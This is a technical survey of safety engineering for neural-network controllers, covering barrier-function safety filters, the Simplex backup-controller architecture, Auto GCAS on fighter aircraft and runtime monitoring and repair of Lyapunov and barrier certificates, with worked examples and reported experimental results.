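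When $z>0$, $\kappa$ affects which initial states converge. For a lightly damped nominal loop, Kiss and colleagues find a critical value of $\kappa$. Below this value, an unstable closed orbit bounds the region of attraction, and trajectories outside the orbit move away from it. Above it, the boundary is the curve of states that converge to the saddle. In the two-state example with $\kappa=1$, that curve is the line $x_2=-0.5$.

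### Proving stability of the filtered loop

The most direct remedy is to include the filter in the stability proof. For a linear plant and one linear constraint, the filtered loop switches between two linear modes, one with the filter acting and one without. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) shows that some trajectories are unbounded if the matrix of the mode with the filter acting has a positive real eigenvalue. The paper also gives conditions for global exponential stability and formulates the design of a suitable nominal controller as a convex problem.

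*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) points out that a plant can diverge by switching repeatedly between two stable modes, so checking that each mode is stable is not enough in general. A single quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases in both modes rules this out. The same paper derives a nominal controller that never triggers the filter. In the two-state example, the alternative controller $\dot x=-x$ has this property for any $\kappa\ge1$.

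The filter also stays inactive if the safe set is a sublevel set of the certified Lyapunov function, with $h=c-V$. The nominal controller then satisfies the barrier condition throughout the set, so Mestres and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence from every point in it. In the two-state example, however, this shrinks the safe set to the small ellipse around the target.

For a neural policy, engineers could in principle apply an existing verifier to the closed loop with the filter included. With one constraint and no input limits, the filter is a formula with a ReLU and a division, which bound propagation can handle. The certified region must exclude any undesired equilibrium and the states that converge to it. Retraining the network would void this stability proof but not the filter's safety guarantee.

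Training can also account for the filter. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) optimises the nominal policy with the filter in place. Before training, a stable equilibrium on a circular obstacle trapped some simulated trajectories, but after training all of them reached the target. This is evidence from sampled starting points, not a proof. One unstable equilibrium apparently remained, as expected from the topological argument.

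### When stopping is not safe

A warehouse robot stuck behind a shelf can usually wait until a planner or a person gives it a new route, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot wait because it needs airspeed to stay up. If its controller regulates only pitch, angle of attack and their rates, an undesired equilibrium in those variables could be a steady descent at the angle-of-attack limit. Every barrier condition would hold while the aircraft lost height, unless the specification also included altitude or terrain.

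Reis and Aguiar add that undesired equilibria on the boundary hold a machine close to failure, so designers must use conservative safety margins. A gust or a small model error could push an aircraft at such a point past the limit.

A filter can weaken stability even when the plant still converges. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a standard barrier filter kept an aircraft's pitch rate within bounds, and every simulated trajectory reached the target. But the filter changed the closed loop's eigenvalues whenever it acted, so the robustness margins of the nominal design no longer applied. These margins are how much delay or error in actuator strength a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) notes that research on robust barrier functions mainly certifies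 safety under such errors rather than the remaining stability margin. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the margins with the filter active.

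## Switching to a verified backup controller

A safety filter leaves the network in the loop but alters its actions, which can stop the plant from converging. The *Simplex architecture* instead disconnects the network when the plant nears danger and gives control to a simpler backup controller with its own stability proof. At every control step, a decision rule chooses which controller drives the plant. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper, who described it in 2001.

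### The switching rule

Suppose an offline proof establishes a Lyapunov function $V$ for the backup controller, with a sublevel set $\{V\le c\}$ inside the allowed set. From any state in $\{V\le c\}$, the backup brings the plant to its target without leaving the sublevel set. The network can therefore control the plant as long as the state is certain to be in $\{V\le c\}$ when the backup takes over.

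This requires a margin, because the software checks the state only once per control period $T$ and the backup takes a further time $\tau$ to engage. Let $r$ be the fastest rate at which $V$ can rise inside the set under any input the actuators can produce. The network keeps control at step $k$ if

$$V(x_k)\le c-r(T+\tau),$$

and otherwise the backup takes over. If one check passes and the next fails, the network acts for at most $T+\tau$ after the last successful check. $V$ is then still at most $c$ when the backup engages, and it falls from there.

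In the two-state loop with $V=0.5x_1^2+2x_1x_2+4.5x_2^2$, suppose the backup applies no input. Its certified region is the ellipse $V\le0.179$. If the network can push the state in any direction at speeds up to 1, then $r=1.84$. With $T=0.02$ and $\tau=0.01$, the margin is 0.055, so the network may act in the inner 69 per cent of the ellipse. With $T=0.1$ and no delay, the margin is 0.184, which exceeds 0.179, so the network never gets control. A sharper bound, which uses the fact that $V$ is flatter near the target, would still allow the network to act where $V\le0.042$.

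The software can also predict the next state instead of using a fixed margin. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write the rule as

$$\text{use the network if } x'\in S\ \text{ and }\ t\ge t_b+T_d;\quad\text{otherwise use the backup.}$$

Here $x'$ is the predicted state one period ahead under the network's proposed action, $S$ is the set from which the backup can recover safely, and $t_b$ is the time of the last switch to the backup. $T_d$ is the minimum time the backup must keep control.

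Their own robot, which has to stay within 1 m of a path, uses a margin to avoid running a simulation on board. In offline simulations, the backup never let the robot stray more than 0.681 m when it started from a recoverable state. The robot travels at most 0.05 m per control period, so they reduced the limit to 0.631 m. This calculation leaves out the robot's heading, which can change by 0.025 radians in the same period and also affects how far the robot strays.

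### The backup's proof becomes the online guarantee

The rule keeps $V$ at or below $c$ while the network has control, and $V$ falls once the backup takes over. The plant therefore always stays in the backup's certified region, which lies inside the allowed set. The online safety guarantee combines the backup's offline stability proof with a check of the current state.

The network affects this argument only through $r$, which depends on the actuators and not on the network's weights. Engineers can therefore retrain the network freely without proving anything about it, as they can with a safety filter, but the backup's plant model must be accurate. The proof can leave out a small neighborhood of the target, because safety requires only that the backup keep the plant inside the region.

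Switching to the backup does not by itself guarantee convergence. A bad network can push the plant to the threshold, the backup can bring it back, and the cycle can repeat forever. A designer who needs convergence can leave the backup in control after a set number of switches. The plant will then converge, whereas a plant with a safety filter can remain stuck on the boundary of its safe set. Simplex also needs no optimisation during operation, but it discards the network's action completely, even when a slight correction would have been enough.

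### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the scheme for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The learned controller is a network with 128 hidden neurons, trained in simulation with an evolution strategy. The backup is a linear controller whose certified region is an ellipsoid, $x^\top Px<1$. When they pushed the real pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The backup took over and brought the pendulum back near upright, and control then returned to the network.

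The network runs under Linux, while the backup and the decision rule run in a separate real-time system on the same chip. A hypervisor, software that isolates operating systems from one another, keeps a crash or intrusion on the Linux side from reaching the backup. In 10,000 measurements, the complete exchange with the network took up to 3.976 ms of the 4 ms control period. The decision rule also switches to the backup when the network's output is missing, so a late output does not endanger the pendulum.

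This implementation switches only after the state has left the ellipsoid, with no margin or prediction. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires a one-step prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited and the true region of attraction appeared much larger than the ellipsoid. To test this, they sampled states on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. The backup recovered from all of them, which is strong experimental evidence that the pendulum is safe, but not a proof.

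Their second machine, a rover driving down a corridor, has no region of attraction. As obstacles get closer, its safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stops the rover. They chose the limits by experiment. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within the 100 ms control period. In another run, a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, but the rover still reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

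### Returning control

If the network regains control as soon as the state falls below the switching threshold, it may push the state back above it one period later. The resulting rapid switching between the two controllers, called *chattering*, wears out actuators and makes the motion rough.

One remedy is to set a lower threshold for returning control to the network than for taking it away. Nesti and colleagues return control when $x^\top Px$ falls below 0.1. Since the pendulum has four state variables, this inner region has 1 per cent of the ellipsoid's volume. In the two-state example, returning control at a tenth of $c$ gives the network at least five periods of 0.02 before the next switch, whatever outputs it produces.

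Another remedy is a minimum time between switches, called a *dwell time*. It addresses a more serious problem, which is that switching between two stable controllers can be unstable. Take the plant $\dot x=u$ with two state variables and these two controllers:

$$u=(-0.1x_1+x_2,\;-10x_1-0.1x_2),\qquad u=(-0.1x_1+10x_2,\;-x_1-0.1x_2).$$

Either controller alone makes the state spiral into the target. From $(1,0)$, a quarter turn under the left-hand controller takes the state to $(0,-3.0)$, and a quarter turn under the other controller then takes it to $(-9.1,0)$. Repeating this pattern makes the state diverge, because each controller takes over just as its own spiral is about to move outwards.

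A long enough dwell time prevents this. If each controller satisfies $\|x(t)\|\le Me^{-\lambda t}\|x(0)\|$, the state ends every interval closer to the target than it began, provided that

$$T_d>\frac{\ln M}{\lambda}.$$

For these two controllers, $M=\sqrt{10}$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so a dwell time above 11.5 time units is sufficient.

An unverified network has no known $M$ or $\lambda$, so a dwell time cannot be used to prove that the whole Simplex loop converges. It only gives the backup controller time to finish a recovery. Jäger and colleagues (2025) set the dwell time $T_d$ to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in their simulations.

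### The cost of a small certified region

If the certified region is small, the backup intervenes often, and a long dwell time then delays the return to the network. The 2025 path-tracking experiment shows how much this can reduce performance. Jäger and colleagues simulated each controller 30 times on a square track. They also included a network that they had made unsafe by stopping its training early.

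| Controller | Largest distance from path | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the 1 m limit, but the combined controllers were hardly faster than the backup alone. The sides of the track are only 7.5 or 10 m long. Once a corner triggers the backup, it drives at up to 0.5 m/s for at least 12.45 seconds, or about 6 m. That leaves the network little of the next side. On a gently curving track, the trained network kept almost all its speed, averaging 0.543 m/s with Simplex and 0.544 m/s without.

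The 0.936 m in the table is also well above the 0.681 m suggested by the offline analysis, which used 1.19 million simulations on random paths. Those simulations did not cover the square track's sharp corners. No proof guaranteed the robot's safety, and it stayed safe because the limit happened to be 1 m.

### Several backups

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replace the simulations with proofs and enlarge the region. They first prove that the backup converges from an ellipsoid around the path for every path curvature in a given range. They then divide the surrounding states into cells. They classify a cell as safe if a rigorous bound on all trajectories starting in it stays within 1 m of the path and enters the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds. This takes about 100 minutes per backup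 on a laptop.

They repeat the calculation for narrow ranges of curvature, because the backup can recover from different states on left and right bends. During operation, the software estimates the range of curvature on the path ahead and uses only the states that are safe for every curvature in that range. This region is at least as large as the set of states that are safe for all curvatures.

The robot also has two backups, one that can recover from more states and one that recovers faster. The network may act if either backup can recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, control can pass only to a faster backup, which limits the number of switches and prevents the backups from rapidly alternating. In 1,000 simulated runs, the path-tracking algorithm that the backups use also replaced the network, and a fault reversed its steering. The robot was on average 0.439 m from the path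 when a backup took over, compared with 0.406 or 0.392 m with only one backup, depending on which one. Having both backups thus let the unverified controller take the robot a few centimetres farther from the path before a backup took over. The robot never strayed more than 0.967 m from the path.

Predicting one control period ahead was enough in those simulations, which used the same equations as the proof, but it was not enough on the real robot. The table gives the largest distance from the path on circular tracks of three curvatures, with the same kind of injected fault.

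| Prediction time | Wide-region backup | Fast backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one period) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The model assumes that the robot's speed and turning rate change instantly and that its wheels never slip. A real robot keeps turning the wrong way for a moment after the backup takes over. Predicting further ahead compensates for this by making the switch happen earlier. With a prediction time of 0.5 seconds, each backup was safe by itself, but the combination broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. This happened when control went directly to the fast backup, so enlarging the region reduced robustness.

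With a 0.75-second prediction, there were no violations in 70 interventions. If the interventions were independent, the true violation rate could be as high as 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The longer prediction is a tuned safety margin and not part of the proof. The rule checks only where the robot would be at the end of the prediction, so it could approve an action that takes the robot out of the recoverable region and back in. If the network then changed its action halfway, the backup might be unable to recover. Also checking the state after one period would prevent this if the model were exact.

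Jäger and colleagues also had a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, drive the robot around an urban test track. They used a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. Excluding the start and finish, the backups intervened about once per run over three runs, for about a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. In the tests on circular tracks, the decision rule took an average of 0.028 ms and a maximum of 4.13 ms of the 50 ms period.

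### Wrong estimates

The decision rule uses an estimated state $\hat x$. If the estimate can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ and the gradient of $V$ in the region is at most $G$, the threshold must drop by another $G\epsilon$. In the two-state example, an error of 0.05 adds 0.092 to the margin. Together with the timing allowance, this restricts the network to the inner 18 per cent of the ellipse.

The scheme fails when the error is larger. If a faulty sensor indicates that the plant is near its target, the rule does not switch to the backup, however far away the plant really is. Switching would not help either if the backup depends on the same sensor.

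The path-tracking robot can similarly misestimate curvature. It fits a circle to nearby points on the path, and Jäger and colleagues found no ideal number of points. A short stretch of path makes the estimate sensitive to noise, which causes needless interventions. A long stretch smooths out sharp bends, so the software may use a region that is too large. Jäger and colleagues chose a long stretch for the real robot, which makes the network's driving smoother but weakens the safety argument at sharp bends.

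### From control to perception

If a self-driving car's network misses an obstacle, a backup controller that relies on the same network would miss it too. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, therefore gives the backup its own obstacle detector, which groups lidar points geometrically and involves no learning. It is guaranteed to find any obstacle of height $H$ at distance $D$ if $H\ge kD+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The formula gives a speed below which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the backup stops the car.

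The geometric detector cannot identify which lane an obstacle is in, so the car also stops for obstacles beside its path. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues let the backup use the network's lane detection. Safety engineers normally forbid the backup from using learned outputs, but Bansal and colleagues permit it if the two functions, such as lane detection and obstacle detection, do not depend on each other's output. They prohibit the backup from using anything that feeds into the network's obstacle detector, because a single fault could then disable both detectors.

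In simulation, they made the network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs per design:

- With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time. Neither version with a backup crashed.
- With the obstacle beside the lane, nothing crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one run. The version with lane detection completed seven.

The improvement is probably too large to be due to chance. However, the guarantee assumes static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. Lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, so one fault could corrupt both, even though neither depends on the other's output. If the network missed an obstacle ahead and also placed it in the next lane, the car would ease off the throttle instead of braking.

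The added risk from such double faults can be large under Bansal and colleagues' own formula, although they call it marginal. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a failure with probability 0.1, an undetected obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane fault misleads the backup half the time. When both faults occur, the probability of failure is 0.1 with Perception Simplex, 0.51 with the new design and 0.91 with no backup.

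*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a Simplex layer beneath controllers that use much larger models. Keeping the backup controller's inputs separate from the network's would be just as important in those systems.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best operational evidence for this kind of protection comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighters, where the nominal controller is a human pilot. The software predicts the path of an automatic recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When recovery is about to become impossible, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, and a good Simplex rule should likewise switch to the backup only when necessary.

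Development of the system began in 1984. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. This implies a failure rate below about 0.2 per cent under similar test conditions, at 95 per cent confidence. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Other counts are higher. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and an Air Force safety official quoted in The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) said it had saved 15 people. The counts differ partly because sources disagree about which saves to attribute to the system. According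 to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts only one as definite.

The most common cause was pilot disorientation. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which a trainee in an F-16 lost consciousness under high acceleration and the system flew the aircraft clear of the ground.

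The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. According to a National Guard report, the 98 per cent figure comes from a test programme modelled on past accidents rather than from service. The success rate in service cannot be calculated from the number of saves alone, because that number leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent.

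Air forces evidently consider the system's record good enough to install it on more aircraft. The US Navy is set to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. In December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israeli F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

Much of this experience applies to learned controllers. The recovery manoeuvre does not depend on why the aircraft is heading for the ground, so it would work equally well if a network had been flying. The record also shows that engineers can make a backup reliable enough to override a trained pilot and selective enough that pilots accept it.

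Other parts of Auto GCAS transfer less well to learned controllers. A pilot who recovers consciousness is unlikely to repeat the dive, but a network that regains control in similar conditions may repeat its mistake immediately, so the rule for returning control matters more. Pilots also rarely fly into the ground, whereas reinforcement learning may produce a policy that routinely flies close to the limit if doing so earns more reward. The backup would then activate far more often than it does for pilots, and even a small failure rate per activation could become serious. Auto GCAS also prevents only collisions with the ground, so a network could still stall the aircraft or hit another one. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system that also prevents collisions in the air.

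### Learned policies in flight

In 2023, learned policies in the US programme Air Combat Evolution flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software, but the defence research agency DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

This resembles Simplex, with a person as both the decision rule and the backup. A pilot can respond to hazards that nobody specified in advance, but has no certified region of attraction and reacts far more slowly than a 4 ms control loop. The dogfights therefore provide little evidence of how well an automatic switch would have worked, particularly as the pilots never had to take over. The October 2026 robot trials give more direct evidence about an automatic switch protecting a learned policy, though only at the speed of a delivery robot.

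## Monitoring the certificate during operation

A Simplex decision rule relies on the offline proof that $V$ will fall once the backup takes over, and a safety filter relies on its model to predict how an action will change $h$. A runtime monitor can test these assumptions. If $V$ falls along every trajectory, it must fall along the machine's current one, and measurements can show whether it does.

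### Testing the conditions on measured states

The test needs the certificate, the measured states and their times, but no model of the plant. If the monitor receives state $x_n$ and then, $\Delta t$ later, state $x_{n+1}$, it calculates

$$\frac{V(x_{n+1})-V(x_n)}{\Delta t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{h(x_{n+1})-h(x_n)}{\Delta t}+\alpha(h(x_n)).$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $V$ has not fallen while the plant is away from its target, or if the barrier expression is negative. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) apply this test to both kinds of certificate in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, and show that the error from estimating the rate of change from two samples shrinks in proportion to $\Delta t$.

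With exact measurements, this error can cause missed violations but not false alarms. If $\dot V$ is negative throughout the interval, $V$ must be lower at the end, so if $V$ is higher, the condition failed somewhere in between. Similarly, if $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$ and the barrier condition holds throughout the interval, $h$ stays at or above $e^{-\kappa\Delta t}$ times its previous value. The monitor raises an alarm only if $h$ falls below a lower threshold, $(1-\kappa\Delta t)$ times its previous value.

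Measurement noise can cause false alarms. In the two-state loop with $V=0.5x_1^2+2x_1x_2+4.5x_2^2$, $V$ changes by up to 1.84 per unit of distance inside the ellipse $V\le0.179$. If each measurement can be wrong by 0.001 and the samples are 0.01 time units apart, the calculated rate of change of $V$ can be wrong by 0.37. In the ellipse, $V$ actually falls at a rate of at most 0.68, and much more slowly near the target. Faster sampling increases the error in the rate because the same measurement error is divided by a shorter time.

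The test is especially useful for stability because no monitor can directly observe a failure to converge. A monitor can, however, observe a rise in $V$ at a definite moment, as Yu and colleagues point out.

### What an alarm shows

If the measurements are accurate, an alarm means either that the certificate was wrong or that the plant violates an assumption of the proof, for example because of an unmodelled load. It does not mean that the plant is in danger.

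Suppose the two-state loop starts at the target and a constant disturbance of 0.1 pushes $x_2$ upward. The state drifts to a new resting point at $(0.4,\,0.1)$, and $V$ rises from 0 to 0.205. The monitor correctly raises an alarm, and the state also leaves the certified ellipse. But $h$ starts at 1, dips only to 0.99 and then rises to 1.3, so the plant ends up farther from its safety limit than it began.

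A monitor that checks only $V$ can also miss a safety violation. It would raise no alarm on the undisturbed trajectory from $(-2,-1)$, which leaves the allowed set while $V$ decreases.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence only about the states the machine has visited. For example, a month of hovering in calm air tests a drone's certificate only near hover. A long run of falling values of $V$ does not prove convergence either, because $V$ could still level off above zero.

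### Verifying the certificate just ahead of the plant

A test on past measurements detects a violation only after it has happened. Yu and colleagues therefore also estimate how soon the plant could reach a forbidden state or one where the barrier condition fails, given a limit on its acceleration. They search for the quickest route by gradient descent, which may not find it, so the plant could reach such a state sooner than estimated.

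Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, replace the estimate with a proof. Their monitor receives the state every $\varepsilon$ seconds and has to give at least $H$ seconds' warning, for example the time a vehicle needs to stop. At each observation it does the following:

1. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach within the next $H+2\varepsilon$ seconds.
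2. Verify the certificate's conditions at every state in that set.
3. Finish before the next observation. If the verification fails, raise an alarm and keep it on.

Their soundness theorem assumes that the computed set contains the trajectory, the verifier is correct, and every check takes less than $\varepsilon$ seconds. Under these assumptions, as long as there is no alarm, the certificate's conditions hold along the trajectory for at least the next $H$ seconds. The period before the first result needs a separate check in advance.

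The extra $2\varepsilon$ allows for the delay in obtaining and replacing a result. A check that starts at time $t$ may not finish until just before $t+\varepsilon$. The monitor then uses its result until the next one arrives, possibly as late as $t+2\varepsilon$. The result must still cover the next $H$ seconds at that point, so the check has to extend to $t+2\varepsilon+H$. If a check takes longer than $\varepsilon$, the monitor can run several in parallel, each with a correspondingly longer horizon.

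The method is practical because the region ahead of the plant is much smaller than the whole state space. If the certificate and the plant have Lipschitz constant $L$, checking the conditions to a precision $c$ requires grid points about $c/L$ apart. A $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 then requires about $(L/c)^d$ points, while a path of length 1 requires only about $L/c$. With $L/c=100$ and six state variables, that is a trillion points for the cube and a hundred for the path.

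A real monitor needs more than a hundred points because the path is not known in advance. If the set of reachable states is 0.05 wide in every direction, its grid has $5^6=15{,}625$ points. That is still far fewer than a trillion, but doubling the width would multiply the number of points by 64. The saving therefore depends on a short horizon and tight bounds on the plant's motion.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the work further for barrier functions that are ReLU networks. Their program expands the reachable set step by step and starts verifying only if the set touches a forbidden state. It then runs a binary search between the current state and the forbidden one to find a linear piece of the network where the barrier function is zero. The program checks that piece and then its neighbours, as far as the reachable set extends.

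The barrier condition depends on the input that the policy chooses. A proof of safety that uses limits on the control input instead of the policy itself must therefore show that every input within those limits satisfies the condition. Showing that some permitted input satisfies it is not enough, because the policy might choose another.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite and must stay within its line of sight. The state consists of three relative positions and three relative velocities, and the control interval is 0.1 seconds. The table shows how many of 323 runs from random starting states produced an alarm.

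| Barrier network | Offline verification | Alarms, 4 s horizon | Alarms, 20 s horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Valid, after 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Invalid, after 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found violations in a certificate that the offline verifier could not settle in two hours. With the 4-second horizon, it raised no alarm in 318 of the 323 runs with the invalid certificate, because the errors were not in the region ahead of the satellite. The monitor raises more alarms with the longer horizon because it checks many more states, most of which the satellite will never visit. The published counts for the eight-layer network at 20 seconds add up to 306 runs instead of 323.

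Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well below the 100 available. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and the study reports only averages. Checks also take longer near the edge of the safe set, where the program has to verify more pieces and a late result would matter most.

This monitor still predicts the plant's motion from a linearised model. It can find errors in the certificate, but its results may be wrong if the real satellite behaves differently from the model. The test on measured states can detect such a mismatch, but it gives no warning in advance. A machine could run both the monitor and the test.

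### Repairing the policy and certificate

States that trigger an alarm are useful training data. Yu and colleagues start with a learned policy and barrier function, run the system from many random starting states, and collect every state where the monitor detects a violation. They then retrain both networks on those states, as offline training does with counterexamples.

Their main test simulates a delivery drone that must avoid 1,024 others. They monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and measured the results over 50 further runs. For comparison, a simpler monitor collected only states that were already unsafe.

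| | Violations collected | Time in safe states | Time with $h\ge0$ | Time with barrier condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Simple monitor | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, best barrier result | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

The certificate monitor collected fewer violations than the simple monitor but improved safety more, probably because it also collects states that precede a collision. The safety figures measure the share of time spent in safe states, so they do not show how many runs included a collision. Each run lasts 120 seconds, so 99.13 per cent means about one second per run in unsafe states, compared with seven before the repair.

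The repaired certificate is still wrong. A valid barrier function is negative at every unsafe state, but this one was non-negative 100 per cent of the time, including the 0.87 per cent when the drone was in unsafe states. A monitor that checked only the sign of $h$ would have missed those violations.

Yu and colleagues also repaired a Lyapunov function for the drone. After 25,000 monitored runs, the function decreased 91 per cent of the time, up from 83 per cent. They state that their method gives no guarantee for a repaired policy, and recommend it only for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time. The method is also more suitable for simulation than for a real machine, because it takes many runs and some of them are unsafe.

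A repair can carry a guarantee if a verifier checks it before use. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, do this when a new obstacle makes some previously allowed states unsafe. They draw a box around the new unsafe states and keep the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside, they try three repairs in order:

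- Keep the policy and refit only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are linear in those weights, so this is a linear program. It enforces them on a grid, with a margin that covers the states in between.
- Adjust the policy as well.
- Retrain both networks for the box.

A final check ensures that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever a trajectory enters or leaves the box. The repair succeeded in all twelve cases that Lv and colleagues report in detail, taking between 10.9 and 932 seconds. In nine of those cases, retraining everything from scratch did not finish within two hours.

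The machine has to be safe while it waits for the repair. An inspection robot can stop for 11 seconds, but a pendulum would fall over. The method also needs a perception system to detect the new obstacle, and if that system misses it, no repair is triggered.

### When the plant is random

If random disturbances act on the plant, $V$ may rise at some steps even though the certificate is valid. A *supermartingale certificate* therefore limits the expected change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a function $B$ that is never negative, is at least 1 at every forbidden state, and satisfies

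$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_{k+1})\mid x_k\big]\le B(x_k)$$

at every safe state. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from $x_0$ is then at most $B(x_0)$. To see why, imagine that the plant freezes when it reaches a forbidden state. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected value of $B$ eventually reaches at least $p$, but it can never exceed its starting value.

Suppose the state moves up or down by 1 at random, stops safely at 0 and is forbidden at 10. If both directions are equally likely, $B(x)=x/10$ is a valid certificate, and the risk of reaching 10 from $x=2$ is 20 per cent. If wear raises the probability of an upward step to 55 per cent, the risk rises to 38 per cent and the certificate is no longer valid. A monitor needs many observations to detect this change, because each step moves $B$ up or down by 0.1, while the expected rise is only 0.01 per step.

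*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates the evidence as winnings in a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step it chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then computes a score $W$ and multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda W$. The score is the change in the certificate's value minus the largest expected change allowed, scaled so that $W\ge-1$.

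While the certificate is valid, the expected score is never positive, so no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. Giacobbe and colleagues set $\delta=0.05$, so the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20. The 5 per cent limit on false alarms covers the whole run, however long it lasts. It applies to each monitor separately, so a hundred machines with valid certificates could produce up to five false alarms on average.

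The stakes affect only how quickly the monitor detects a real violation. Giacobbe and colleagues choose them from past scores by weighting all scores equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from states near the current one. They tested the monitors on a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a linear controller for a moving mass. The table shows how many of 50 runs produced an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay, measured in observations.

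| Disturbance | Observations with a violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Inflow bursts, probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflow bursts, probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

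In the building, the certificate fails only at some temperatures and holds by a wide margin at others, so the average over a whole run looks normal. Only the monitor that compares nearby states detects the problem. All three monitors have difficulty detecting small violations. With 5 per cent weaker feedback, the certificate fails at every observation, yet most runs end without an alarm. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the detection delay, a bound that quadruples when the violation halves.

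They then applied disturbances to 16 learned policies with neural certificates. The monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43 per cent of runs, compared with about 11 per cent for each of the other monitors. Nobody had established in which runs the certificates failed, so these figures are not detection rates.

Cao and colleagues use a similar betting monitor for runs of limited length and vary the alarm threshold over time. Starting the threshold high avoids early false alarms, while starting it low gives earlier warnings but weakens the guarantee. The low-start setting in their experiments would raise a 5 per cent limit on false alarms to about 14 per cent.

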